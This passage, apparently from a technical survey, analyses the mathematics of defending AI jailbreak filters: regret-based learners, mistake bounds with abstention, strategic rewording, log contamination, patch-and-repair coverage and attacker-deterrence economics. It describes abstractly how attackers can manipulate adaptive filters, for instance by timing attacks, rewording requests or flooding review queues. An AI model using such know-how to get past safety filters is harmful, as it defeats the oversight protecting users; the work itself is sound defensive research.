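Even then, the protection may be weak. In the three-filter game, it takes about 11,900 rounds, or more than 32 years of daily choices, before the bound rules out a gain as large as the 0.083 a round from waiting. Hartline also gives a game in which the constant can be as large as we like. If the moderator's payoffs from two filters differ by at most 0.01 a round, while attackers gain 1 from one filter and nothing from the other, a swap regret of only 0.005 a round can be worth 0.5 a round to the attackers. The algorithm may do better than these worst-case bounds, but that isn't guaranteed.

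The computation is easy for ten filters and impossible for a billion, since the standard methods need at least on the order of $N^3$ steps in total for N filters. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) gives a method whose computation per round grows only in proportion to N. If an algorithm has average external regret ε after M rounds, this method has swap regret of at most ε + 1/d after $M^d$ rounds. It helps when there are very many filters and the regret target is loose. For ten filters and a target of 0.1, it would need more than 10⁴⁰ rounds, so the standard methods are far better.

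Low swap regret also doesn't guarantee low policy regret. In the earlier example with a lenient and a strict filter, Hedge chose between only two filters and had a swap regret of about 9, yet it lost 544 when the strict filter would have lost 200.

### How attackers find their best plan

The waiting plan assumes that attackers know the moderator's losses. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) study planners who know only their own payoffs and must discover their best commitment by playing. They construct games in which a planner with M actions can find that commitment in a number of rounds polynomial in M against any learner with low swap regret, but needs exponentially many against a particular mean-based learner.

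The difference comes from memory. To see how a mean-based learner responds to one action, the planner must repeat that action until it dominates the history, so each test takes longer than all the earlier ones combined. If each test doubles the history, testing 30 actions takes about a billion rounds. With a low-swap-regret learner, the planner sees the response much sooner.

A moderator who switches to a low-swap-regret algorithm may therefore help uninformed attackers find their best steady attack, while limiting what informed attackers can gain beyond it. I think the limit matters more, because attackers may be able to guess a filter's losses from the company's published tests.

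Calculating the best plan is hard even for an attacker with full knowledge. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find a plan against mean-based learners that gains within a small fixed amount per round of the best plan's gain. This gives a moderator little reassurance, because attackers can benefit from plans that aren't the best. The plan of staying quiet for half the game took only simple arithmetic to work out, and it raised their gain by a third.

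In a zero-sum game with three filters and 1,000 rounds, Hedge's regret bound limits the planner's total gain above the minimax value to about 23, but the planner can still collect part of that. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) reports such gains in a randomly generated game with 30 actions on each side, so they don't depend on specially built examples. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that noise in the learner's scores doesn't reliably prevent them.

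### Recent work on learners that resist manipulation

A filter that adapts quickly can still be exploited. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) gives an example in which the learner has low external regret over every stretch of the game, however short or recent. Each side has three actions, and a planner who switches at the right moments earns about 1/2 a round against this learner, compared with a Stackelberg value of 1/3.

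Fikioris and colleagues' main result concerns learners with a budget, such as a moderator with limited hours of human review. No such learner can guarantee low regret against every opponent, because whether it should use its budget now or save it depends on attacks that haven't happened yet. Their algorithm still prevents manipulation. It forecasts the opponent's next move, chooses the best response the budget allows, and keeps its forecasts accurate on average for each response separately. The planner can then gain at most on the order of √T more than its budget-adjusted Stackelberg value in every game.

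The algorithm runs efficiently, but the bound is large. With ten kinds of attack, ten filters and a budget of half the maximum loss per round, the bound over a year of daily rounds is about 1,100, ignoring constants, although attackers couldn't gain more than 365 in that time. The algorithm also needs full feedback, which moderators rarely have.

*Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) shows that a broad class of simple algorithms can resist manipulation in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. It leaves open how far this extends to other settings. Resisting manipulation also isn't always in the learner's interest. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues point to contract problems in which the learner and the planner both earn more when the learner uses a manipulable algorithm.

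Several moderators may face the same attackers, or one company may have separate teams updating its input and output filters. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, prove that a planner can manipulate a group of independent learners even if each has low swap regret. They construct algorithms that prevent this, but the learners must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, meaning a set of choices where no learner could do better by changing only its own. Nobody knows an efficient way to do that in general, and the paper proves that any efficient algorithms with the same guarantees would provide one.

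Learners who share secret random numbers can avoid this problem by acting as a single learner. Two teams in one company could do this easily, but competing companies would have to trust each other with the information that attackers most want.

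## Limits on the number of mistakes, with abstention and hidden outcomes

Regret guarantees compare the moderator with an alternative, and when attackers adapt, it is hard to say what that alternative would have lost. A mistake bound avoids this comparison by capping the total number of wrong decisions, whatever attackers send and for however long. It assumes that one fixed rule labels every request correctly and that this rule belongs to a class the moderator knows in advance. In this section, each request is a round.

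### How Halving limits mistakes

The Halving algorithm is the simplest example.

1. List every rule that might be the true one.
2. When a request arrives, let each remaining rule vote on whether it is harmful, and follow the majority.
3. After a mistake, delete every rule that voted with the majority.

After each mistake, the moderator discards at least half of the remaining rules, and never the true one. It therefore makes at most nine mistakes with 1,000 rules, and at most 29 with a billion. Attackers who know the algorithm can decide when those mistakes happen, but the moderator learns more about the true rule from each one.

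The true rule makes no mistakes on the logged requests and would have made none on the requests attackers would have sent in response to it. If each mistake adds 1 to the loss, external regret and policy regret against this rule both equal the moderator's number of mistakes.

Halving's bound can be much too high. Suppose each of a billion rules flags one request as harmful, a different one for each rule. Halving's bound is 29 mistakes, but a moderator who allows everything until something goes wrong makes only one. The fewest mistakes a deterministic moderator can guarantee for a class of rules is the class's Littlestone dimension. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) defines this dimension with a tree of requests. The attacker sends the request at the top, sees the moderator's decision, declares the opposite label correct,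 and follows that label's branch to the next request. Every path through the tree must agree with some rule in the class. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree. An algorithm that Nick Littlestone published in the 1980s never makes more mistakes than this.

For some very simple classes the tree never ends. Suppose every request has a danger score between 0 and 1, and a request is harmful if its score is at or above an unknown cutoff. An attacker sends a request that scores 0.5. If the moderator allows it, the cutoff turns out to be 0.5 or lower, and if the moderator blocks it, the cutoff turns out to be higher. The attacker then sends a request that scores at the midpoint of the remaining interval, and can repeat this forever.

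Rounding the scores restores a finite bound. With 1,000 possible scores, Halving makes at most nine mistakes. Rounding helps much less when there are many features. If a linear rule has 4,000 weights of 16 bits each, there are 2^64,000 possible rules, so Halving's bound is 64,000 mistakes. Running Halving would also be infeasible, because it would have to count a vote from every rule.

Requests drawn at random from a fixed distribution are much easier to learn from than hostile ones. For random requests, a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is enough to keep mistakes rare. A class "shatters" a set of requests if it contains a rule for every possible way of labelling them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Cutoffs have a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff blocks a score of 0.3 while allowing 0.7.

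### When senders reword their requests

Halving's proof assumes that a request's label depends only on its text. But the label may depend on what the sender wants, while the sender words the request to get past the filter, as with the spam filter that GRINDER trains. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, show that Halving can then make a mistake in every round.

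Restated for a safety filter, their example has an honest user whose question has an original wording and ten possible rephrasings. There are ten candidate rules, and each allows only one wording, a different rephrasing for each rule. Under any one of these rules, the user would find the allowed rephrasing and get an answer. But the moderator follows the majority vote of the rules, and no wording gets more than one vote in ten, so all eleven are blocked. The user gains nothing by rephrasing, sends the original, and gets a refusal. The moderator can't delete any rule after this mistake, because the user would have gotten an answer under every one of them, so the next person with the same question gets the same refusal.

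The repair is to require far fewer votes to allow a wording. If senders can choose among at most Δ rephrasings, the filter allows any wording that at least a fraction 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining rules would allow. With ten rephrasings, that is one rule in twelve. If a harmful request gets through, the moderator deletes the rules that allowed it, which are at least a twelfth of those remaining. If an honest user gets a refusal, each of the eleven wordings (the original and ten rephrasings) had less than a twelfth of the votes, so at least a twelfth of the rules would have blocked all eleven, and the moderator deletes those. Starting with N rules, the filter makes at most (Δ + 2) ln N mistakes. For 1,000 rules and ten rephrasings, the cap is 82 instead of nine.

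Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that a deterministic moderator may have to make Δ − 1 mistakes. Randomising can help, but two of their randomised algorithms allow every request at random moments. This gives senders no reason to reword their requests, so they reveal their original text. A moderator who did this would be answering dangerous questions to collect data.

Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, show how to convert any standard algorithm with a mistake bound into one that handles rewording. If senders have at most k rephrasings and the moderator sees the original request before choosing its rule, the bound grows by a factor of about log k. If the moderator sees only the reworded request, the factor is about k, ignoring a logarithmic factor, and no deterministic algorithm can do much better. For 1,000 rephrasings, the two factors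 are about ten and about a thousand. The larger one applies to jailbreaks because a moderator normally sees only the finished prompt.

For jailbreaks, k is practically unlimited, but some mistake bounds can still hold. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024) adapts Littlestone's tree to reworded requests and gives the smallest mistake bound that any deterministic learner can guarantee, which can be finite even when k is infinite. But the learner has to know which requests senders can turn into which others, and nobody knows this for jailbreaks.

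### Abstaining on doubtful requests

A filter that may abstain can handle cutoffs without rounding. If it abstains whenever a score falls between the highest score known to be harmless and the lowest known to be harmful, it never makes a mistake. The 100th ordinary request falls in this gap only if it has the highest harmless score or the lowest harmful score of the first 100, which has a probability of at most 2/100. Over a million ordinary requests, the expected number of abstentions is at most about 29. Attackers can add any number of requests, but if the moderator learns the labels, those requests can only narrow the gap.

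Abstaining whenever in doubt doesn't work for every class of rules. If each rule flags a single request, any request the moderator hasn't seen before might be the harmful one, so the moderator must sometimes classify requests it is unsure about, or it will abstain on nearly all new traffic.

Goel and colleagues introduced a model of this problem. Each round runs as follows.

1. Attackers decide whether to inject a request.
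2. If they do, they may write anything. If they don't, an ordinary request arrives, drawn at random from a fixed distribution.
3. The filter labels the request harmless or harmful, or abstains.
4. The moderator learns the true label, but never learns whether attackers injected the request.

A wrong label always counts as a mistake, but an abstention counts against the filter only if the request was ordinary. We call this a false abstention. Attackers can therefore inject nearly all of the requests without using up the filter's allowance for false abstentions.

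This accounting fits a filter that blocks when in doubt, because blocking an attacker's request does the moderator almost no harm. One mismatch is that blocking an ordinary request that happens to be harmful counts as a false abstention, even though blocking it was right. The accounting fits escalation to human reviewers much less well, because every escalated request takes up a reviewer's time, whoever sent it. Attackers could therefore fill the queue with doubtful requests without adding any loss in the model.

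### One number that limits both kinds of error

The best current results, from 2026, are in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*. Suppose first that the moderator knows the distribution of ordinary traffic, and that the class of rules has VC dimension d. For any positive number β that the moderator chooses,

$$\text{mistakes} \le \frac{d \log(1+\beta)}{\log(4/3)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{false abstentions}] \le \frac{2T}{\beta}$$

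These bounds hold even if attackers adapt to everything the filter has done. The table gives their values for d = 10 and a million requests.

| β | Mistakes, at most | Expected false abstentions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 160 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 240 | 2,000 |
| 4,000 | 288 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 480 | 2 |

With β = 4,000, false abstentions are at most 0.05% of traffic, about the share that Anthropic's newest bounty-tested filter flagged for refusal.

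At the rate in the first section's example, a million requests would include about 2,000 jailbreaks, so 240 misses would be 12% of them. But the cap on mistakes doesn't depend on T. If the filter runs for a year at the same rate and receives 73,000 jailbreaks, β = 1,000 still allows only 240 mistakes in total, and false abstentions stay at or below 0.2% of traffic.

The proof measures how much the moderator still doesn't know. Let V be the set of rules that remain possible, and let $\rho_k(V)$ be the probability that V shatters k random ordinary requests. The paper combines these probabilities into a single number, the potential:

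$$\Theta(V) = \sum_{k=0}^{d} \beta^k \rho_k(V)$$

The potential, which the filter uses in every round, starts at no more than $(1+\beta)^d$. It never falls below 1, because the true rule always remains possible, which keeps $\rho_0$ at 1.

1. Compute what the potential would be if the new request were harmless, and what it would be if the request were harmful.
2. If both values exceed three quarters of the current potential, abstain.
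3. Otherwise, predict the label with the larger value.
4. After a mistake, delete the rules that disagree with the true label.

After a mistake, the true label is the one with the smaller value, so the potential falls to at most three quarters of what it was. M mistakes therefore require $(3/4)^M (1+\beta)^d \ge 1$, and solving for M gives the first bound. This part of the argument doesn't depend on where the requests come from.

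The second bound depends on how rarely ordinary requests cause abstentions. The filter abstains only when the two values add up to more than 1.5 times the current potential. Their sum exceeds the potential by at most an amount that measures how often V shatters the new request together with k random ordinary ones. If the new request is also ordinary, this is the same as shattering k + 1 random requests. The potential gives k + 1 requests β times as much weight as k requests, so the excess averages at most 1/β of the potential. Since an abstention requires an excess of more than half the potential, an ordinary request causes one with probability at most 2/β, by Markov's inequality.

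For cutoffs, the potential is 1 + βp, where p is the share of ordinary traffic that falls in the gap. Suppose β is 1,000, the gap holds 10% of traffic, and a new request arrives with 3% below it and 7% above it. The potential is 101, and it would fall to 71 if the request were harmless, since only the part above it would stay uncertain, or to 31 if it were harmful. The filter predicts "harmless", so a mistake would cut the potential to 31. Once the gap holds less than about a thousandth of traffic, a mistake would no longer shrink the potential enough, and the filter starts to abstain.

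Goel and colleagues had tracked the shattering probabilities one at a time, starting a new count of mistakes for each k. Their bound therefore grew with d² instead of d.

Knowing the distribution is a very strong requirement. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) notes that obtaining the access to the distribution that Goel and colleagues assumed would naively take $T^{O(d)}$ samples. If the exponent is exactly d, the example in the table would need 10⁶⁰ ordinary requests.

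### When attackers contaminate the log

A moderator who doesn't know the distribution can't safely estimate it from the log, because attackers sent some of the logged requests. An attacker could inject thousands of copies of one request, which would make the moderator's remaining uncertainty look far smaller than it is.

The 2026 algorithm therefore replaces the probabilities with a weighted count. It finds every set of past requests that could have any combination of labels consistent with the rest of the log, gives a set of k requests the weight β^k, and adds up the weights. Each new request can raise this total by a factor of at most 1 + β, and each mistake still cuts it by a quarter. This makes the number of mistakes roughly proportional to βT, so β now has to be small.

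The proof bounds false abstentions by reordering the ordinary requests. In any log, only about 2d/β requests would make the filter abstain if they arrived last. If attackers fixed their injections in advance, each ordinary request so far is equally likely to be the latest one, so the probability of a false abstention falls as ordinary requests accumulate. The argument fails for adaptive attackers because they could have injected different requests if the ordinary ones had arrived in a different order.

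The moderator can trade one error against the other by choosing any α from 0 to 1. Here are the resulting rates, without constants.

| Ordinary traffic | Injections | Mistakes | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Adaptive | d log β | T/β |
| Unknown | Fixed in advance | T^α | d T^(1−α) |
| Unknown | Adaptive, linear rules with p features | T^α + p⁵ log⁵ T | p⁵ T^(1−α) log⁵ T |

When attackers fix their injections in advance, no algorithm can improve on these rates. Yu and Blanchard had reached T^(3/4) for both errors in February 2026. For a million requests, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, while √T is 1,000.

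However, the constants in these bounds matter. For a simpler version of the algorithm, with d = 10 and a million requests, choosing β = √(d/T) gives at most about 10,900 mistakes and 39,000 expected false abstentions. The filter could miss all 2,000 jailbreaks and stay well within the bound on mistakes. With known traffic, the corresponding figures were 240 mistakes and 2,000 false abstentions.

Edelman and Goel proved that even a class of VC dimension 1 can force about √T errors over T requests when traffic is unknown. For a million requests, that is about 1,000 errors.

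1. Divide the requests into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. Each block draws on its own 1,000 possible requests, exactly one of which is harmful.
2. Pick one block at random to be the ordinary traffic. Attackers inject all the others.
3. Until the harmful request in a block appears, each new one has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being it. Allowing the request therefore risks a mistake with that probability.
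4. Abstaining also costs about a thousandth, because that is the chance that the block is the ordinary one.

Both choices risk errors, and over a million requests the expected errors add up to a few hundred. A moderator who knew the distribution would recognise the ordinary block and could abstain freely in all the others.

The known guarantees against adaptive attackers cover only classes of rules for which a limited number of labels can't produce too many different sets of still-possible rules. Linear rules qualify, but with two features (p = 2) and a million requests (T = 1,000,000), the p⁵ log⁵ T in their guarantee is about 16 million, which is more than the number of requests. Nobody knows whether every class with finite VC dimension is learnable against adaptive attackers when the traffic distribution is unknown.

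### When abstaining hides the answer

All the results so far assume the moderator learns the label even when it abstains. With censored feedback, abstaining hides the label, and the cautious filter for cutoffs fails completely. The gap covers every score at the start, so the filter abstains on the first request, learns nothing, and abstains on every later one.

*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* has the filter store every request without its label and use labels only after mistakes. If the filter stored only the requests whose labels it received, its own decisions would determine which requests those were, and they would no longer be a random sample of ordinary traffic. The filter also forgets the deleted rules at regular intervals, which limits how many different sets of rules the proof has to cover.

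If attackers fix their injections in advance, the rates are the same as with full feedback, except that the bound on false abstentions has an extra term of order d log³(2T). For d = 10 and a million requests, this term is about 30,500, which is about ten times the main term at β = √(d/T).

The theory assumes that a filter learns the correct answer whenever it makes a decision. This assumption fits the paper's example, a processor that guesses which way a program will branch and soon finds out. But a moderator who lets a jailbreak through often never finds out.

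The algorithm for known traffic can tolerate some hidden outcomes, because it needs labels only for its mistakes. An unnoticed miss leaves the potential unchanged, so the same jailbreak can work again. If investigators have an independent 1 in 50 chance of noticing each mistake, and notice it immediately when they do, the number of noticed mistakes is still at most 240, but the expected total can reach 12,000. Delays would add more mistakes, since attackers can reuse a jailbreak until the moderator learns of it.

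### Learning from one's own old labels

A moderator with too few labels may train a new filter on the old filter's decisions. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues, 2025) reports that large content-moderation systems often do this, and studies what happens when an adversary exploits it. In each round of the paper's model, the learner announces a rule and then sees an input with a label. The label is either the true one or the one that an earlier rule of the learner would have given, and the learner can't tell which. Only errors on rounds with true labels count as mistakes.

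For cutoffs on a scale of N points, the best possible bound on mistakes rises from about log N to about N. With 1,000 possible scores, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes instead of nine.

Halving fails here because it moves the cutoff back and forth. Suppose it has labeled a score of 0.6 harmless at one time and harmful at another, and the correct label is still uncertain. The adversary can now show either label for 0.6 as often as it likes, since either could be a replay. The learner can never determine the correct label, and mistakes can continue for the rest of the game.

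A safe learner moves the cutoff in only one direction. It might begin by allowing everything and lower the cutoff just enough to cover each harmful request it discovers. None of its earlier rules could have called that request harmful, so the label must be true. The drawback is that the cutoff may fall by only one point at a time. A moderator could also start by blocking everything and loosen the filter as it confirms that blocked requests were harmless. All its mistakes would then be refusals of honest users, but it would need appeals or audits to find them.

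Dmitriev and colleagues point out that a learner who knew which labels were replays could ignore them and get the ordinary mistake bound back. A moderator can identify replays by recording whether each label came from a person or from an earlier filter. I would do that before trying more elaborate algorithms.

### Whether real filters meet the premises

Ordinary traffic to a chatbot changes with new products, school terms and the news. In the known-traffic model, such changes can increase false abstentions but can't raise the cap on mistakes, because that cap holds for any distribution the moderator assumes. If no kind of request becomes more than three times as common as the moderator assumed, expected false abstentions at most triple, from 2,000 to 6,000 in the example. This limit doesn't apply if a completely new kind of honest request appears.

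When the traffic is unknown and the injections are fixed in advance, the proof requires only that ordinary requests arrive in random order. Even this weaker condition fails when a product launches in December, because requests about it all arrive that month.

The assumption that the rule stays fixed is harder to defend. Anthropic, for instance, loosened its rules on finding software vulnerabilities within a few months. A moderator that changes its policy has to restore the deleted rules and allow for another 240 mistakes, so four changes in a year would raise the cap to 1,200.

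Wrong labels are worse because nothing marks them as wrong. If a reviewer mistakenly labels a harmless request as harmful and the filter uses that label, the filter may delete the true rule. The potential can then fall below 1, and the cap no longer applies. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), a thesis, derives a learner that tolerates random label errors, but only for cutoffs and known traffic. Reviewers' errors are probably not random, since the requests that are hardest to judge are often the ones attackers have disguised.

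The third premise is that the class has a low VC dimension. A linear rule with nine features has a VC dimension of 10, as in the worked example. A linear probe on 4,000 activations has a VC dimension of 4,001, and with β = 1,000 the cap on mistakes rises to about 96,000. Computing the potential would also typically take time exponential in the dimension, so nobody could run the algorithm on such a probe.

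Using only nine features keeps the cap on mistakes manageable but makes it less likely that any rule in the class is always right. Attackers write jailbreaks to resemble harmless requests on the features the filter measures. If a jailbreak and a harmless request have the same nine scores, every rule in the class gets one of them wrong. The moderator can add features until it can tell the two apart, but each added feature raises the cap on mistakes, and attackers can look for another matching pair.

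## Finding and repairing weaknesses: coverage and deterrence

Mistake bounds assume that the moderator's class of rules includes one that is always right. In practice, someone reports a jailbreak, engineers patch the filter, and the next report comes in. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask what this piecemeal process can guarantee. They describe a filter only by the set of attacks it stops, so no single rule has to account for all its decisions.

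### How repairs add up

Suppose N attacks get past the filter at the start. We call an attack "open" while it still works. Each round is one cycle of testing and patching. The guarantee depends on three assumptions.

1. **Discovery.** In every round, the moderator finds each open attack with probability at least ε, whatever has happened so far.
2. **Repair.** By the next round, the filter stops every attack the moderator found.
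3. **Retention.** Later updates never reopen an attack.

Under these assumptions, an attack survives each round with probability at most 1 − ε, so it is still open after t rounds with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. The chance that at least one of the N attacks is open can't exceed the sum of their separate chances:

$$P(\text{some attack is still open after } t \text{ rounds}) \le N(1-\varepsilon)^t$$

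The rounds don't have to be independent, and attackers may adapt, as long as the moderator's chance of discovery never falls below ε. This condition excludes an attacker who hides a jailbreak so well that the moderator has no chance of finding it.

Take N = 1,000 and ε = 0.01. To be 95% sure that no attack is open, the moderator needs the bound to fall to 0.05. Majumdar and Chavan's simplified formula gives the number of rounds as

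$$t \ge \frac{\ln(N/0.05)}{\varepsilon} = \frac{\ln 20{,}000}{0.01} \approx 990.3$$

The answer is therefore 991 rounds (solving the original inequality exactly gives 986). This takes 2.7 years at one round a day, or about 133 years at one round per seven-week generation of classifiers.

Most of the repairs happen much sooner, and closing the last few attacks takes most of the time. On average, at most 366 of the 1,000 attacks are still open after 100 rounds, and at most 26 after 365.

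By the formula, the number of rounds needed grows slowly with the number of attacks N if ε stays fixed. At ε = 0.01, a million attacks would need only 1,682 rounds. But finding each open attack with probability 0.01 means finding an average of ten attacks in the first round if 1,000 are open, and 10,000 if a million are. A team that can handle only ten reports a round can't keep ε at 0.01 as N grows. If ε fell to 0.001, even 1,000 attacks would take 9,904 rounds.

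Repairs don't have to work every time. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, and failed attempts don't undo earlier repairs, the moderator can replace ε with ε/2. The 991 rounds then become 1,981.

The theorem doesn't limit the harm that attackers do before a repair. It also doesn't account for honest users, so a filter that refused every request would satisfy it immediately.

### One repair for many attacks

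Many jailbreaks are variations on the same trick, and a good patch can stop them together. Majumdar and Chavan illustrate this with a moderator who tests one of the N attacks at random in each round. If a repair stops only the attack tested, closing all of them takes an average of

$$N\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots + \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

rounds. For 1,000 attacks, that is about 7,485 rounds, including 1,000 just to come across the last one. Now suppose the attacks form 20 families of 50, and one repair stops a whole family. The same formula with 20 in place of N gives about 72 rounds.

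The gain from repairing whole families depends on whether the moderator discovers attacks independently. Suppose it again finds each attack with probability 0.01 per round. If the discoveries are independent, the moderator finds at least one member of a family of 50 with probability $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 0.39. It then needs 12 rounds to be 95% sure that every family is closed, compared with 986 if it repairs each attack separately. But if one tester finds either all 50 or none, the family's chance of discovery is still 0.01 per round, and the moderator needs 597 rounds.

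### When new attacks keep arriving

Each new ability an AI model gains can bring new attacks. A model that accepts longer prompts is exposed to jailbreaks that were previously too long, and one that can read documents is exposed to instructions hidden in them.

Majumdar and Chavan prove that if every attack has some fixed chance of discovery from the time it becomes possible, and the other assumptions hold, the moderator eventually closes each one with probability 1. Even so, there may never be a day when all of them are closed. For example, if the list of attacks is endless and the moderator closes one a day, in order, it closes the thousandth on day 1,000 and eventually reaches every other attack, but on any given day infinitely many are still open.

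A finite example is closer to a moderator's situation. Suppose ten new attacks become possible every day, and the moderator finds each open attack with probability 0.01 a day. An attack lasts 100 days on average, and fewer than one in 1,000 lasts two years. But the number of open attacks settles at around 1,000, and an attacker who only needs one that works today can choose from all of them.

The chance of discovery may also fall over time, for example because testers turn to newer problems. Majumdar and Chavan show that eventual repair is still certain if the chances in successive rounds add up to infinity. If the chance of finding an attack is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability that it is still open after 1,000 rounds is 1/1,001. If the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite, and the probability that the moderator never finds the attack is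 1/2.

### Limits on a filter that never changes

Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every forbidden prompt. His proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved.

1. Assume that a policy forbids infinitely many prompts, and choose a large number n. Only finitely many computer programs have length n or less, so some forbidden prompts are too complicated for any of them to print.
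2. Suppose a checker could prove this about some forbidden prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted one, and print that prompt.
3. The search program can be much shorter than n, because writing down the number n takes only about log n bits. It would then print a prompt that no program so short can print, which is a contradiction.

The checker can't prove some true statements about forbidden prompts. But these statements are about the length of the programs that print a prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without computing that length. Suppose the policy forbids every prompt containing a certain word. It forbids infinitely many prompts, so the proof applies, but a simple text search catches them all. The theorem therefore doesn't establish Vassilev's conclusion that every filter will miss some jailbreak.

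*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) makes the more careful claim that a filter can enforce a policy exactly only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine in finite time whether a text complies. A ban on a single word is decidable, but a ban on printing any program that would ever delete a file is not, because no general method can predict what every program will do. The paper advises anyone who writes an undecidable policy to expect enforcement errors.

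Even if every fixed filter misses something, a moderator who keeps updating can still close each attack eventually. In the example with an endless list, the filter is incomplete every day, but the attacks it misses keep changing. This is impossible with a finite list. If the moderator closes every attack on a finite list, the filter is complete on that list from the last repair date on.

A filter could in principle store every forbidden prompt up to some length, but with 100,000 possible tokens, there are $10^{5{,}000}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens. Vassilev acknowledges that nobody could test all the prompts that fit in a modern model, and he recommends continually searching for new attacks and adding them to the policy.

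Defences that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them face another limit. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a rewriter can't make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and always rewrites similar prompts in similar ways. If an attacker gradually changes a safe prompt into an unsafe one, the rewriter leaves every safe version alone. It can't suddenly make a large change at the boundary, so the prompt on the boundary also gets through unchanged. A filter that refuses everything above a threshold avoids this problem because it can treat two nearly identical prompts differently.

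### The race to find a weakness

Majumdar and Chavan also ask how much a moderator should spend on finding and repairing weaknesses. In their Stackelberg game, the moderator first commits to two rates. The discovery rate m is how fast it finds weaknesses that no one has exploited yet, and the repair rate μ is how fast it fixes those that an attacker is already exploiting. With time in months, m = 1 means discovery takes a month on average.

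The attacker then chooses an amount of search effort a. This costs c per unit and finds the weakness at a rate of ra, where r is the attacker's productivity. The attacker gets there first with probability ra/(ra + m). The exploit then works for 1/μ months on average and is worth v a month. The attacker's expected profit is

$$\frac{v}{\mu} \cdot \frac{ra}{ra+m} - ca$$

The attacker adds effort until another unit costs as much as it brings in. At that point,

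$$ra + m = \sqrt{\frac{\theta m}{\mu}}, \qquad \theta = \frac{vr}{c}$$

A high θ means that searching is rewarding. The probability of a compromise is therefore

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{m\mu}{\theta}}$$

as long as mμ is less than θ. Once mμ reaches θ, searching no longer pays, and the attacker stays away.

Suppose m = μ = 1 and θ = 4. The attacker and the moderator both search at a rate of 1, so the attacker finds a weakness first half the time. A compromise lasts a month, so each weakness leads to an average of 0.5 months of compromise.

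Now suppose the moderator doubles μ. If the attacker searched as hard as before, the probability of a compromise would still be one half, and faster repair would cut the average compromised time to 0.25 months. But faster repair also makes an exploit worth less, so the attacker lowers its search rate to 0.41. This reduces the probability of a compromise to 0.29 and the average time to 0.15 months. Doubling m instead would also lower the probability to 0.29, but each compromise would still last a month, so the average would be 0.29 months. Doubling both rates makes mμ equal to 4 and deters the attacker completely.

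Attackers sometimes search harder when the moderator finds weaknesses faster. If m rises from 0.25 to 1 while μ stays at 1, the attacker tries to keep up by raising its search rate from 0.75 to 1. The moderator still benefits, because the probability of a compromise falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

The moderator can influence r through what the filter tells people. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a guardrail that blocks unauthorised actions by AI agents, using simulated attackers who read every refusal. The attackers achieved 30.3% of their goals when the guardrail gave a fixed refusal and 39.3% when it explained its reasons. Training the guardrail's decisions and messages together brought attack success down to 31.1%. The agents also completed 68.4% of their legitimate tasks under attack, compared with 58.6% under the fixed refusal.

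Attackers also differ in θ. With m = μ = 1, a hobbyist with θ = 1 stays away, while a state programme with θ = 100 succeeds 90% of the time.

In this model, an exploit's value grows with the time it works. This assumption fits a criminal who sells access to a jailbroken model, but not someone who needs a single answer, since they keep the answer after the jailbreak is closed. If that answer is worth V to the attacker, deterrence requires m to be at least Vr/c, and the speed of repair makes no difference.

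### When deterrence costs too much

A moderator who could deter attackers may still prefer not to. Suppose the moderator loses 8 for each month of compromise, and again m = μ = 1 and θ = 4. If the moderator can increase only m, the first small increase reduces expected losses by 2 per unit of m, and this saving falls to 1 per unit at m = 4, where attackers give up. If a unit costs more than 2, the moderator should buy none. If it costs less than 1, the moderator should buy enough to deter attackers. Between these prices, the moderator should buy some extra discovery and accept some attacks.

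The next table assumes that a unit of discovery costs 1.5 and a unit of repair costs 2. The total cost includes expected losses.

| Moderator's choice | m | μ | Chance of compromise | Average months of compromise | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| Best choice if only discovery is for sale | 1.78 | 1 | 33% | 0.33 | 3.83 |
| Best choice overall | 1.09 | 1.63 | 33% | 0.20 | 3.03 |
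| Cheapest deterrence | 2.31 | 1.73 | 0% | 0 | 3.43 |

The best choice leaves a one-in-three chance of compromise. It makes compromises shorter than buying only discovery would, but no rarer. The moderator would switch to deterrence if a month of compromise cost it 12 or more.

The numbers in Majumdar and Chavan's examples are illustrative, and nobody has measured m, μ or θ for a real filter. The conclusion also depends on whose losses count. If a jailbreak causes losses of 20 a month for society but only 8 for the company, the company will stop short of deterrence even though deterrence would be better for society.

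### Whether one repair reaches the whole family

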